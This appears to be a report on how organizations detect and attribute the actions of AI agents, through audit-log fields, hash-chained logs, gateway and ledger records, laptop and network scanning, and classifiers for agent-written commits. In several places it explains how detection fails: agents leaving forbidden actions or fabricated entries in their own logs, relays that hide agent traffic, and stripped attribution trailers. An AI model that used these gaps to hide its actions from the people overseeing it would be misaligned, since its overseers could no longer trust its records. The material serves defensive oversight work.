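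Google Workspace Studio lets staff build agents, called flows, without writing code. The Actor field in the audit log holds the employee's email address whether the employee or their flow acted, so an investigator also has to check the "By an agent" field to tell them apart. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), Drive and Gmail entries now include the flow's identifier and owner, but only for newly created flows. Administrators can choose whether colleagues see the flow's name or the owner's name on its work. According to Quinney's *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (2026), the audit log records the flow and the user whose authority it used, whichever name colleagues see.

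The agent fields have gaps. In the Studio log, the field for an agent's product supports only Studio flows so far. Gmail leaves agent details out of its message delivery events. Gmail's documented fields include the flow's identifier but no run identifier, so an investigator can tell which flow sent an email but may have to match times to find the run. The "User approved" field shows "True" if someone approved the action and otherwise stays blank, so an investigator can't tell from a blank field whether anyone was asked.

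When Google's Gemini assistant reads Gmail messages for a user, the log entry lists the client type as "API" and Gemini as the application, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

GitHub's log always sets `actor_is_agent` to true for events that GitHub classes as agentic, and it includes a session number if an agent session produced the event. Other events may have no agent field. For example, GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for the actor, the token and the client software when a billing plan changes, but none for an agent. If a developer gives a coding agent a personal access token, the log will presumably show the developer as the actor and a personal token as the means of login. GitHub records token details for actions outside its website, so an agent that clicks through the developer's browser would leave even less evidence.

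Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the audit log also omits the prompts that users send from their own computers to Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub has started to fill that gap with a separate stream of prompts, responses and tool calls, announced in *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The preview is open only to certain enterprise customers, and GitHub trims any message that would make a record larger than one megabyte.

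### Making later changes visible

Even an accurate entry may not stay accurate. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, could edit the log and remove invoice-agent's name. Hash chaining makes such edits visible. The log stores a hash with each entry, computed from the entry's text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Any change to the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, so the table below uses short invented ones. Suppose someone changes the second entry to "ana opened ticket 310".

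| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | invoice-agent for ana read email 77 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | invoice-agent for ana opened ticket 310 | b82c | 09d7 |
| 3 | invoice-agent for ana read bill 1042 | 61e4 | c55a |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 09d7 for the second entry, where the log has b82c. The third entry's text is unchanged, but its hash no longer matches either because it depends on the second hash.

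The editor could also replace the stored hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for genome design, acknowledges this weakness in the tool's audit log. Someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the entries from any point and recompute every later hash. They could also delete the last entry, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. To catch either change, Acme needs to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the administrator's control. An auditor who holds "61e4, three entries" will notice if the log now ends in c55a or has only two entries.

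A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different outside parties. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defense in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of the log before anyone accepts it.

None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the agent used Ana's password to read the email, the first entry would be "ana read email 77". The log would hash that text, the auditor would store the hash, and every later check would succeed. The chain would show that nobody had changed the entry, but the entry still wouldn't mention the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that anchoring a hash can prove that a record existed and hasn't changed, but doesn't automatically prove who wrote it, who authorized the action or whether the content is true.

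A chain can't reveal events that were never recorded either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents. The system protects the events that reach the recorder, but the paper explicitly excludes ensuring that all events reach it from the system's goals.

### Choosing where to log

A company can reduce the risk of missing or invented entries by moving the log out of the agent's control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure is unsurprising because a chain only checks that entries haven't changed since the software wrote them.

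*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also shows why an agent's signed log can't prove that the agent stayed within its permissions. If the agent leaves a forbidden action out of the log, the remaining entries and their signatures are exactly the same as if the action had never happened. Proving a violation is easier, because one authenticated record of an action, checked against a complete list of the agent's permissions, can be enough.

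Still, the agent's own log has details that no other log has. It can include Ana's instructions, the tools the agent called and the files it changed on her laptop. An investigator who relies on it has to trust the agent's software and everyone who can alter that software or its files. On a laptop, that usually includes the employee under investigation. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, deals with part of this problem by having the platform that operates the log sign the entries. The agent doesn't hold the signing key, so it can't forge entries.

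A gateway is a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' requests. It reads the token before forwarding the request, so it can log both invoice-agent and Ana, along with a task identifier. If the gateway then swaps the token for a plain API key, its log may be the only one outside the agent that contains the agent's name. An investigator who relies on this log has to trust whoever runs the gateway and assume that agents can't bypass it. The second assumption is weaker, because an agent in Ana's browser doesn't send its requests through the gateway.

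The ledger is in the best position to record every change to its data, including changes by agents that bypassed the gateway. Its log depends on the ledger's administrators, and it gets names from the login server, so it can't record an agent's name that the server never sent.

Acme should treat the ledger's log as the main record of what happened and use the gateway's log to fill in who did it. Comparing the two can also expose faults. If the gateway records a request from invoice-agent but the ledger shows only Ana making the same change a moment later, a connector has probably dropped the actor field. If the ledger shows that invoice-agent's credential was used but the gateway has no matching request, either the gateway failed to log it or something is using that credential without going through the gateway.

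The comparison is much weaker evidence if one administrator can edit both logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that people must still trust the operator of an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no edits) if the operator runs it on its own systems. Acme could have different people administer the gateway and the ledger, and send the latest hash from each to its outside auditor every day. An administrator could still rewrite the current day's entries, but the auditor would notice changes to the previous day's.

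## Finding agents on company computers and networks

An agent that works inside Ana's own session looks like Ana in the finance system's log, so Acme has to search for it on her laptop or in her network traffic. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source tool for searching laptops. It runs on Windows and scans each machine once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds.

### What different agents leave behind

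Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a laptop into six layers. The table compares what they found in each layer for two agents on the same machine: Claude Code (Anthropic's packaged coding agent) and a short Python script they wrote to imitate an agent.

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software identity | Program name, install path, publisher's signature | `claude.exe` in its usual folder | Only `python.exe` |
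| Running activity | Command line, parent and child processes | Runs command shells | Runs a command shell |
| Network | Open connections and the service at the other end | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions and packages | Editor extension, package, launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP definitions, model addresses | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
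| History | Windows's traces of past programs, dates of history folders | Recent activity in a project folder | Nothing |

The script left only a connection and a command shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. Both disappear when the script stops.

Most agents fall between these two. The next table lists Canale and Soulis's nine classes of agents and the layers where each is usually easiest to find.

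| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Identity, activity, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT's desktop app | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Add-ons for other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
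| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
| Browsers with agents, AI browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Activity, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays | Activity, configuration |

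Some of this software isn't an agent. Ollama only runs a model, and an MCP server only supplies tools, but finding either gives an investigator a reason to look further. One agent can also fall into several classes. For example, Claude Code can run as an editor add-on and start its own MCP servers.

A search for known products will miss home-made agents. Defender, Microsoft's security software, looks for a fixed list of agents that includes Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. It counts one agent for each combination of user, device and product, so if one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device, it appears as a single entry. The administrators' page for these results was still in preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

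Defender's agent discovery and Agent Detector both cover only Windows. The dedicated computer in Petri's example is a Mac mini, so neither tool would find the agent on it. Petri recommends preventing employees from registering their own devices.

### What network monitoring misses

Acme could also watch its network. A web proxy, a server through which a company routes its staff's traffic, can compare each connection with a catalog of known services. Canale and Soulis give several reasons why this can miss agents.

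The proxy's record doesn't show which program opened the connection. If Ana's script uses the same Anthropic models as an application Acme has approved, both connect to the same place. The proxy also misses local models, and when Ana works from home, her traffic may not pass through it.

Proxy logs can also miss agents that use a relay, a server that forwards requests to a model provider. Anyone can run a relay under an ordinary-looking domain name, and the proxy then records a connection to that domain instead of the provider's. Most agents let users switch to a relay by changing a single setting.

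Many model providers also put their services behind a content-delivery network, whose shared servers carry traffic for many unrelated websites. The connection's IP address then identifies the delivery network but not the provider. A proxy can often still read the website's name when the connection opens. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, hides that name, although the laptop's lookup of the name may still reveal it.

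Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of packets, which can reveal which language model is in use. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models. Their classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average recall across the ten models), compared with 10% for guessing. But the classifier was trained on all ten models and tested only on their traffic. The test didn't measure how often it would mistake other office network traffic, such as backups, software updates and video calls, for a model's.

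Agents' traffic also has recognizable patterns. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used traffic to tell 50 cloud-hosted agents apart with 86.7% accuracy. An image generator, for instance, produces some text, a pause and then a large burst of data. The study recorded traffic between a user and a hosted agent, whereas an agent on Ana's laptop would produce traffic between itself and a model. The method is also intrusive. The researchers used the agent preferences of 49 real participants to guess each person's occupation from 12 broad groups, and the correct group was among their top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

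It is even harder to tell from traffic whether an agent is misbehaving. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, includes a test of 13 methods for identifying risky activity. All had accuracy above 90%, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious cases.

Even with a perfect traffic classifier, Acme would need data from the laptop to identify which program and user made a connection.

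### Why behavior alone can't identify an agent

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behavior, but this method can confuse agents with ordinary developer tools, because both hold connections and run commands. For example, when a developer installs a package with npm, a common JavaScript tool, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs the package's install scripts in a command shell.

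Canale and Soulis turn this into a formal argument. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

For a program p, β(p) is its behavior, which includes its child processes and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identities, ι(p), are names and addresses, such as its publisher and the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioral twins if they have the same behavior, β(a) = β(b), but different identities, ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

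Now take a detector f that uses only β. It receives the same input for both twins, so it must return the same answer:

f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and an ordinary program look identical to a detector, it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the program. A detector that gives scores does no better, because it gives both the same score. On a set of agents each paired with an identical-looking program, its ROC AUC would be exactly 0.5.

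It is easy to build an ordinary automation script that behaves like an AI agent. Suppose an agent's script contacts a model service every five seconds and sends commands to a shell. Replacing the model service with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, turns it into an ordinary automation script that behaves in the same way.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how common twins are, which depends on how much behavior the detector measures. If β contains only "has a connection" and "runs a shell", npm is a twin of many agents. Canale and Soulis concede that richer timing features might separate real agents from real automation. A language model usually streams its reply in small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after the reply ends. A package download has neither pattern. The traffic studies suggest that such features are informative. But Pouryousef and colleagues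 compared models with one another, and Zhang and colleagues compared agents with one another, so a test of real agents against real automation is still needed.

Windows keeps a list of which program owns each connection, so on a laptop a detector can usually try to identify the service directly, which is simpler than inferring it from timing.

### How Agent Detector reaches a finding

Suppose Ana runs a Python script that sends bills to one of Anthropic's models and executes the commands it returns. If a scan happens while the script is working, Agent Detector goes through these steps:

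1. It reads the lists that Windows keeps of running processes, open connections and recently looked-up internet names. One entry shows that `python.exe`, running under Ana's account, has an open connection.
2. It looks up the remote address in a catalog with 184 entries for model services and related sites. Anthropic reserves a range of addresses for its API, and this address falls within it.
3. It marks `python.exe` as connected to a model. It would skip a browser at this point, because the company's web proxy already covers browsers.
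4. It checks the children and grandchildren of `python.exe` for a command shell or another program that runs code. It finds `cmd.exe` and reports a probable agent with medium confidence.
5. It adds whatever other evidence it has and produces one finding for each tool and user.

The second step is less reliable when a model provider uses a shared delivery network. The detector searches the laptop's DNS cache, a short-lived record of internet names and their addresses, for a provider whose name recently led to the address the program connected to. Because other websites may share that address, the connection alone counts as low-confidence evidence. The finding reaches medium confidence only if the program also runs a shell.

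Configuration can expose agents that the catalog doesn't cover. If a setting such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` points to an unknown server, the detector reports a possible relay. It also treats a client's connection to a port that local models normally use as a connection to a model. Installed packages, editor extensions and MCP definitions show that a tool is present even when it isn't running, and Windows's execution history can show that someone used it recently. The detector labels each finding as active, recent, installed or residue (files left over from a removed tool).

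These labels can be misleading. The detector once reported traces of GitHub's command-line agent on a laptop that didn't have it, because another GitHub product had started using the same folder. "Active" can also mean that a background service is running while nobody uses the application.

The central rule can miss agents and can also flag fixed scripts. It misses an agent that edits files or makes web requests within its own process and never starts a shell. Suppose Ben has a nightly script that asks a model to summarize the day's orders and then runs a command to archive them. Agent Detector would label the script a probable agent because it contacts a model and runs a shell, but it isn't an agent, since Ben chose every step in advance.

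### Results from one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one Windows 11 laptop, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. They ran the full set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. In each run they started a program, waited eight seconds, and watched it for 24 seconds while the detector scanned three times.

Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real model service with an invalid key, received an error, and sent a harmless command to a shell. Some used a relay, a local model or an automated browser instead. The three components were a program that loaded model-running software, a standalone MCP server, and a client that called a model but had no tools.

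Three of the benign workloads were behavioral twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted PyPI, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing packages and building software. The last was a loop of git commands that inherited a model-address setting but did not use it.

The study compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules. The first flagged only programs with known names. The second flagged any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The third applied the same test only to interpreters such as Python. The table shows the results with an ordinary user's rights. A program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

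| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Connection and shell, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Connection and shell, any program | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed the agent with a local model and the agent that controlled a browser. Elsewhere on the laptop, the any-program rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows file manager.

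Agent Detector also flagged all three AI components. But its perfect score owes something to how the researchers ran the test:

- It flagged two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. With administrator rights, it missed one of them in every run and its recall fell to 92%.
- The researchers had used the same workloads to fix earlier versions. One version had flagged the git loop, and the next had missed every agent whose provider was behind a shared delivery network. Those cases show that the fixes work, but they aren't an independent test.
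- Every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was freshest.
- No benign workload resembled Ben's script, which uses a model and runs commands in a fixed order. The test therefore didn't try the mistake that the rule seems most likely to make.

The synthetic agents were also unusually similar to their twins. They received error messages instead of streamed replies, so the timing pattern that might distinguish a real agent was missing. The test is strong evidence against the two simple rules, but it is not evidence for or against a detector based on timing.

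A bench this small can show that a method fails on a particular kind of program. One twin can prove that a rule can't separate it from the matching agent, and more laptops wouldn't change that. Its error rates are unreliable, though. Even if the nine benign workloads were a random sample of office software, zero flags out of nine would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 34%. The precision figures also depend on how many twins the researchers included. With 30 twins instead of three, the precision of the interpreter rule would have fallen from 69% to below 25%.

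### Agents that come and go

A scan records a single moment, so it can miss real agents, which don't keep their connections open all the time. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis ran a synthetic agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The detector reported the agent in 15 scans, or about 38%, and found it with a shell open in four. If the agent had used a provider behind a shared delivery network, the detector would have needed to see the open shell to reach medium confidence.

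Suppose Ana's script behaves like this and runs for ten minutes a day. An hourly scan has about a one-in-six chance of running during those ten minutes, so the chance of detecting the script on a given day is about 6%. Over 20 working days, the chance rises to roughly 70% if the timing varies. If the script and the scan both run on fixed schedules, the scan may miss the script every day. Something similar happened in the main test, where the detector caught the same intermittent agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights and in none of the five with administrator rights. The scans and the agent's calls were both so regular that a difference of about a second determined whether the detector caught the agent.

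An agent that never closes its connection can be hard to find for the opposite reason. It looks up the provider's name once, and the DNS cache soon discards the answer. The researchers kept agents connected to four providers behind shared delivery networks for six minutes and repeated this three times. All the agents stayed connected, but the detector couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, whose cached answers last at most a minute, it stopped identifying them within 55 seconds. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that has been connected to one of these providers for most of an hour.

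The detector also missed an agent that exited after five seconds, one that used an unlisted relay written into its code, and one running inside Windows's built-in Linux system, which is a virtual machine. It also cannot detect cloud agents, including those connected to a mailbox.

Continuous monitoring would close part of this gap. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record each process as it starts and each domain name it looks up. Acme could search those records for a program that looked up a model provider's domain and then started a shell, even if the program ran for only a few seconds. Petri recommends similar searches of Defender's records, as well as searches for browsers running without a visible window. The drawback of continuous monitoring is that it produces a steady stream of data from every laptop.

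Researchers have built more detailed monitors with eBPF, which runs small programs inside an operating system's kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) intercepts an agent's messages to its model before they are encrypted and matches them to the agent's actions on the computer. This could help with Ben's script, because the messages might show whether the model chose the command. Using this method also means reading what employees and their agents write.

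Matching becomes harder when an action happens later. An agent might write a script today that the computer's scheduler starts tomorrow. The scheduler is then the script's parent, so neither Agent Detector's search of children and grandchildren nor AgentSight would connect the script to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process or file that the exchange affects, and then to a separate program that later uses the file. The monitor slowed the system by less than 8% on average.

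### Informing employees before blocking their agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it opens a window on the employee's screen. The window lists the detected tools and marks each as approved or not. Below the list, it shows the company's rules, a link to its AI policy and someone to contact. The window has no close button, and the employee has to tick a box before its only button works. It returns after every scan for as long as the agent is installed, so an employee could see it about eight times in a working day.

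Each acceptance creates a log entry under the employee's account that records the tools and the version of the text. The entry doesn't prove that the employee read the text. Any program running as Ana, including her agent, can write the same entry.

Canale and Soulis chose not to let the detector block anything. They argue that telling well-meaning employees about the policy is often enough, and that blocking would push people toward personal devices. Companies that want to block a program already have software that can do so using the detector's findings.

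Their case for finding agents early rests partly on a model of how unapproved software spreads. Agents leave behind scripts and MCP servers that nobody approved, and some of these can create more. If Xₜ is the number of such items in month t, then

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

The company retires a share δ of the items each month, but it can't deliberately retire items it hasn't found. A share φ of the items can act on their own, and each of those creates σ new items a month. The Aₜ employees with unapproved agents create ρ items each. If σφ is larger than δ, the total number of items grows exponentially. Nobody has measured σ, so the model isn't evidence that this is happening at any real company.

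Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, describes scans that run without notifying employees. Microsoft (2026) also offers policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw, a personal agent that can execute commands and edit files.

The argument for informing employees first is plausible, but the study didn't test whether the notice changes what they do. People may learn to click through a window that appears every hour. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this risk and suggest starting with a silent trial, so a company can correct false alarms before interrupting anyone.

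The response also depends on what the agent can do. If Ana's script only reads bills, Acme can reasonably start by sending her a notice with a link to the five-minute registration form. If it can approve payments, Acme should immediately block that permission in the finance system, because the script could send money before Ana reads the notice.

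## Telling agent commits from human commits in code repositories

Scanning an organization's laptops doesn't detect agents that run on other people's computers. An open-source project may accept changes from thousands of strangers, and a company's own developers may run agents in a vendor's cloud. Repository maintainers have to look for signs of agents in what is submitted to the repository.

Code reaches a repository in commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author's name, a short message and a diff (the lines added and removed). A pull request asks a project to accept one or more commits, and adds a title and a description. Suppose Leo, a developer at Acme, asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the billing program. The commit might carry this message:

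```
Fix rounding of sales tax on split invoices

- Round each line before adding up the total
- Add a test for invoices with three or more lines

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

The author field contains Leo's name because the agent worked under his account. Only the last line, an attribution trailer, names the tool. If Leo deletes it, the commit looks like his own work.

### Marks that agents leave

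| Mark | Example | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot account | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` as the author | The agent's vendor |
| Attribution trailer | `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | The user, in the settings or by editing the message |
| Tool link | A link to the agent's session in the description | Anyone who can edit the description |
| Branch name | A name that starts with `codex/` or `cursor/` | Anyone who creates a branch |

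Bot accounts are the most reliable of these marks and branch names the least. For *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched GitHub for agents' work from January 2024 to April 2026. They accepted text that an agent adds to a pull request and, for some agents, a vendor-controlled account as evidence, but never a branch name alone. They excluded 38% of their 4.56 million candidate pull requests, nearly all because the branch name was the only evidence. Including those would have raised the total from 2.8 million to about 4.5 million.

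Some agents leave only one mark that identifies their commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) recognized GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by their accounts. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so the study could recognize it only by the trailer in its commit messages. The study left out OpenAI's Codex because neither method identified its commits.

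### How the marks get lost

Leo doesn't have to delete the trailer each time. Horikawa and colleagues point out that Claude Code lets users replace it with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's VS Code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. The number of marked commits could therefore fall because a vendor changed a setting, even if developers are using agents as much as before.

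Merging can also obscure who wrote what. Many projects "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into one. If an agent wrote three of the commits and a person wrote two, the combined commit has one label for both the agent's and the person's work, or no label.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analyzed 14,300 commits and found that the choice of tool was the strongest predictor of whether a developer explicitly credited AI. About 30% of the commits did so, but that isn't the disclosure rate among all developers who use AI, because 95% of the sample mentioned an AI tool in some way. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits from a prototyping course and found no trailers from coding agents. When students disclosed AI use, they did so in ordinary prose.

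### What projects ask contributors to disclose

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, found that projects that ask for disclosure commonly ask which tool a contributor used and how much of the work it did. The picoclaw project requires every pull request to state whether its code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers, asks agents and people who use them to disclose this in the pull request's title "for expedited processing". That gives contributors a reason to disclose, whereas the workers in Atlassian's study were penalized for it. The study of guidelines does not establish whether contributors follow these rules.

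Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, agreed in 2025 that contributors should disclose their tools, and the written policy arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). At first the policy asked for an `Assisted-by` trailer with the agent's name and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the model's name gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information.

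On October 8, 2026, the maintainers decided at a summit in Prague to drop the trailer requirement, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) also treated the change as settled. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called it a proposal, so the written rules may have taken longer to change.

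The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes a summit report that suggests putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would see it there, but it wouldn't be in the commit message, so someone who searches the code's history years later would probably miss it. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect.

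The kernel's other safeguard is a `Signed-off-by` line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, bars agents from adding this line and makes the human who adds it fully responsible for the patch. The line therefore identifies the person responsible for the code, who may not have written it.

One argument against the trailer was that nobody could enforce it. A kernel developer wrote in a mailing-list discussion that contributors can deny having used AI and "there is no definite proof". Another developer, in a reply about removing the requirement, thought bad AI patches were usually easy to recognize from their overwritten descriptions and useless comments. They suggested having an AI review tool flag these patches, which would "probably be more reliable" than asking people to add the trailer. Three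 studies have tested how well software can recognize agents' work this way.

### Telling five known agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tried to identify which agent had written a pull request. Ghaleb took 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. For each one, Ghaleb computed 41 features, such as the length of the description, the number of files changed and the share of commits with messages longer than one line. A classifier that combines many small decision trees then predicted which of the five agents had written it.

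The classifier's F1 score was 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 97.2% average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of the total. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 to Devin. If each agent counted equally, the average would be about 89%.

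The study included no pull requests written by people. If Leo wrote one entirely by hand, the classifier would still have to attribute it to one of the five agents. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the method would detect an undisclosed agent.

Some of the apparent differences in style also came from the marks. The most important feature was the share of commits with multi-line messages, and a trailer adds a line. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a follow-up study in August, removed the marks before computing the features. The share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. *AgenTag* also corrected the January study's claim that Codex stood out for detailed, multi-line messages. Codex actually stands out for short messages, with a median of 35 characters.

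### Separating agents from people

AgenTag also addressed the harder question of whether an agent or a person wrote a pull request. Ghaleb added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. The study removed trailers, tool links, vendors' standard text and any remaining tool names so that the classifier would rely on habits instead of marks.

A language encoder turned each title, description and commit message into a list of numbers. A second model learned to place pull requests from the same class close together. AgenTag classifies a new pull request by whether it lies closer to the center of the agents' group or the people's.

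The table shows the results with equal numbers from each class, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Information used | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Code only | 0.65 |
| Title and description | 0.85 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.88 |
| All of these, plus features such as the number of files changed | 0.89 |

The prose describing code changes was much more useful for identifying agents than the code itself. 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan", and 74% of Claude Code's use commit messages with a summary line followed by bullet points. Earlier research on human programmers found instead that code style was the best guide to who wrote a program. Ghaleb suggests that agents write conventional code but describe it distinctively.

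Some of the score could have come from differences between projects, because the human pull requests came from more popular repositories. When the study matched the repositories by popularity, the full detector's score fell from 0.89 to 0.86. A stricter test used only repositories with both human and agent pull requests, and evaluated the detector on repositories absent from its training data. In that test, the version that used only titles and descriptions scored 0.81, down from 0.85. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the author rather than the project.

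In a test of identifying which agent had written a pull request, removing the marks lowered the F1 for Codex only from 0.99 to 0.98, but lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45. The larger drop matters because Claude Code is the agent that normally commits under a developer's name.

Prose is also easy to change. Leo could add a line to his project's instruction file that tells the agent to write short, plain messages. Ghaleb acknowledges that this would take less effort than modifying the tool and could lower the detector's accuracy.

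### 7.8 million commits with the marks removed

Horikawa and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). The commits came from three 15-month periods: one before AI coding assistants existed, one after assistants arrived but before agents did, and one from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were widely available.

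In the last period, the researchers found about 170,000 commits with a recognized agent's mark. Claude Code wrote 141,034 of these and Copilot 27,179. The other three agents contributed fewer than 1,600 between them. The researchers labeled a commit as human if it had no recognized AI mark and didn't come from a known bot.

They then removed the agents' marks and trained several detectors to tell agent commits from human ones. Every test used repositories that the detector hadn't seen in training. The tests kept the real proportion of agent commits, which was 5.9% of 2.7 million. One detector used XGBoost, a decision-tree method, with 32 numerical features of the message and the change. Another used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in a commit and how rare it is in other commits.

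| Detector | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| TF-IDF, message and diff | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| TF-IDF, diff only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

Out of 1,000 commits, 59 by agents and 941 labeled human, the most precise detector would flag about 88, of which 29 would be by agents and 59 labeled human. It would miss the other 30 agent commits.

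The detectors mostly measure how much the author wrote. In a typical repository, the median commit message from Claude Code has 73 words, compared with 10 for a person. A baseline that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached a ROC AUC of 0.789, practically the same as the score of XGBoost with 32 features.

To see what else the detectors had learned, the researchers compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language. XGBoost's ROC AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for Claude Code, close to chance, and from 0.824 to 0.692 for Copilot. On these matched commits, TF-IDF on the code alone did little better than chance for either agent. The detectors can mistake a developer who writes long commit messages for Claude Code, and can miss Claude Code's commits if someone shortens the messages.

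Human commit messages have also been getting longer, which may make detection harder. XGBoost scored 0.841 when trained against human commits from before agents became available, but 0.792 when trained against current ones.

More capable models didn't solve the problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol scored 0.802 after seeing 16 labeled examples and XGBoost scored 0.783, a difference that could be due to chance. CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and text, did best, scoring 0.852 from the commit message alone but 0.589 from the code alone. At the real share of agent commits, the message-only version's precision would have been about 17%.

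Identifying marks left in the text can also inflate a result. In the study's comparison by size, TF-IDF reached 0.907 for Copilot when the researchers kept co-author trailers and "Initial plan" lines, and 0.737 when they removed them.

### New agents and later months

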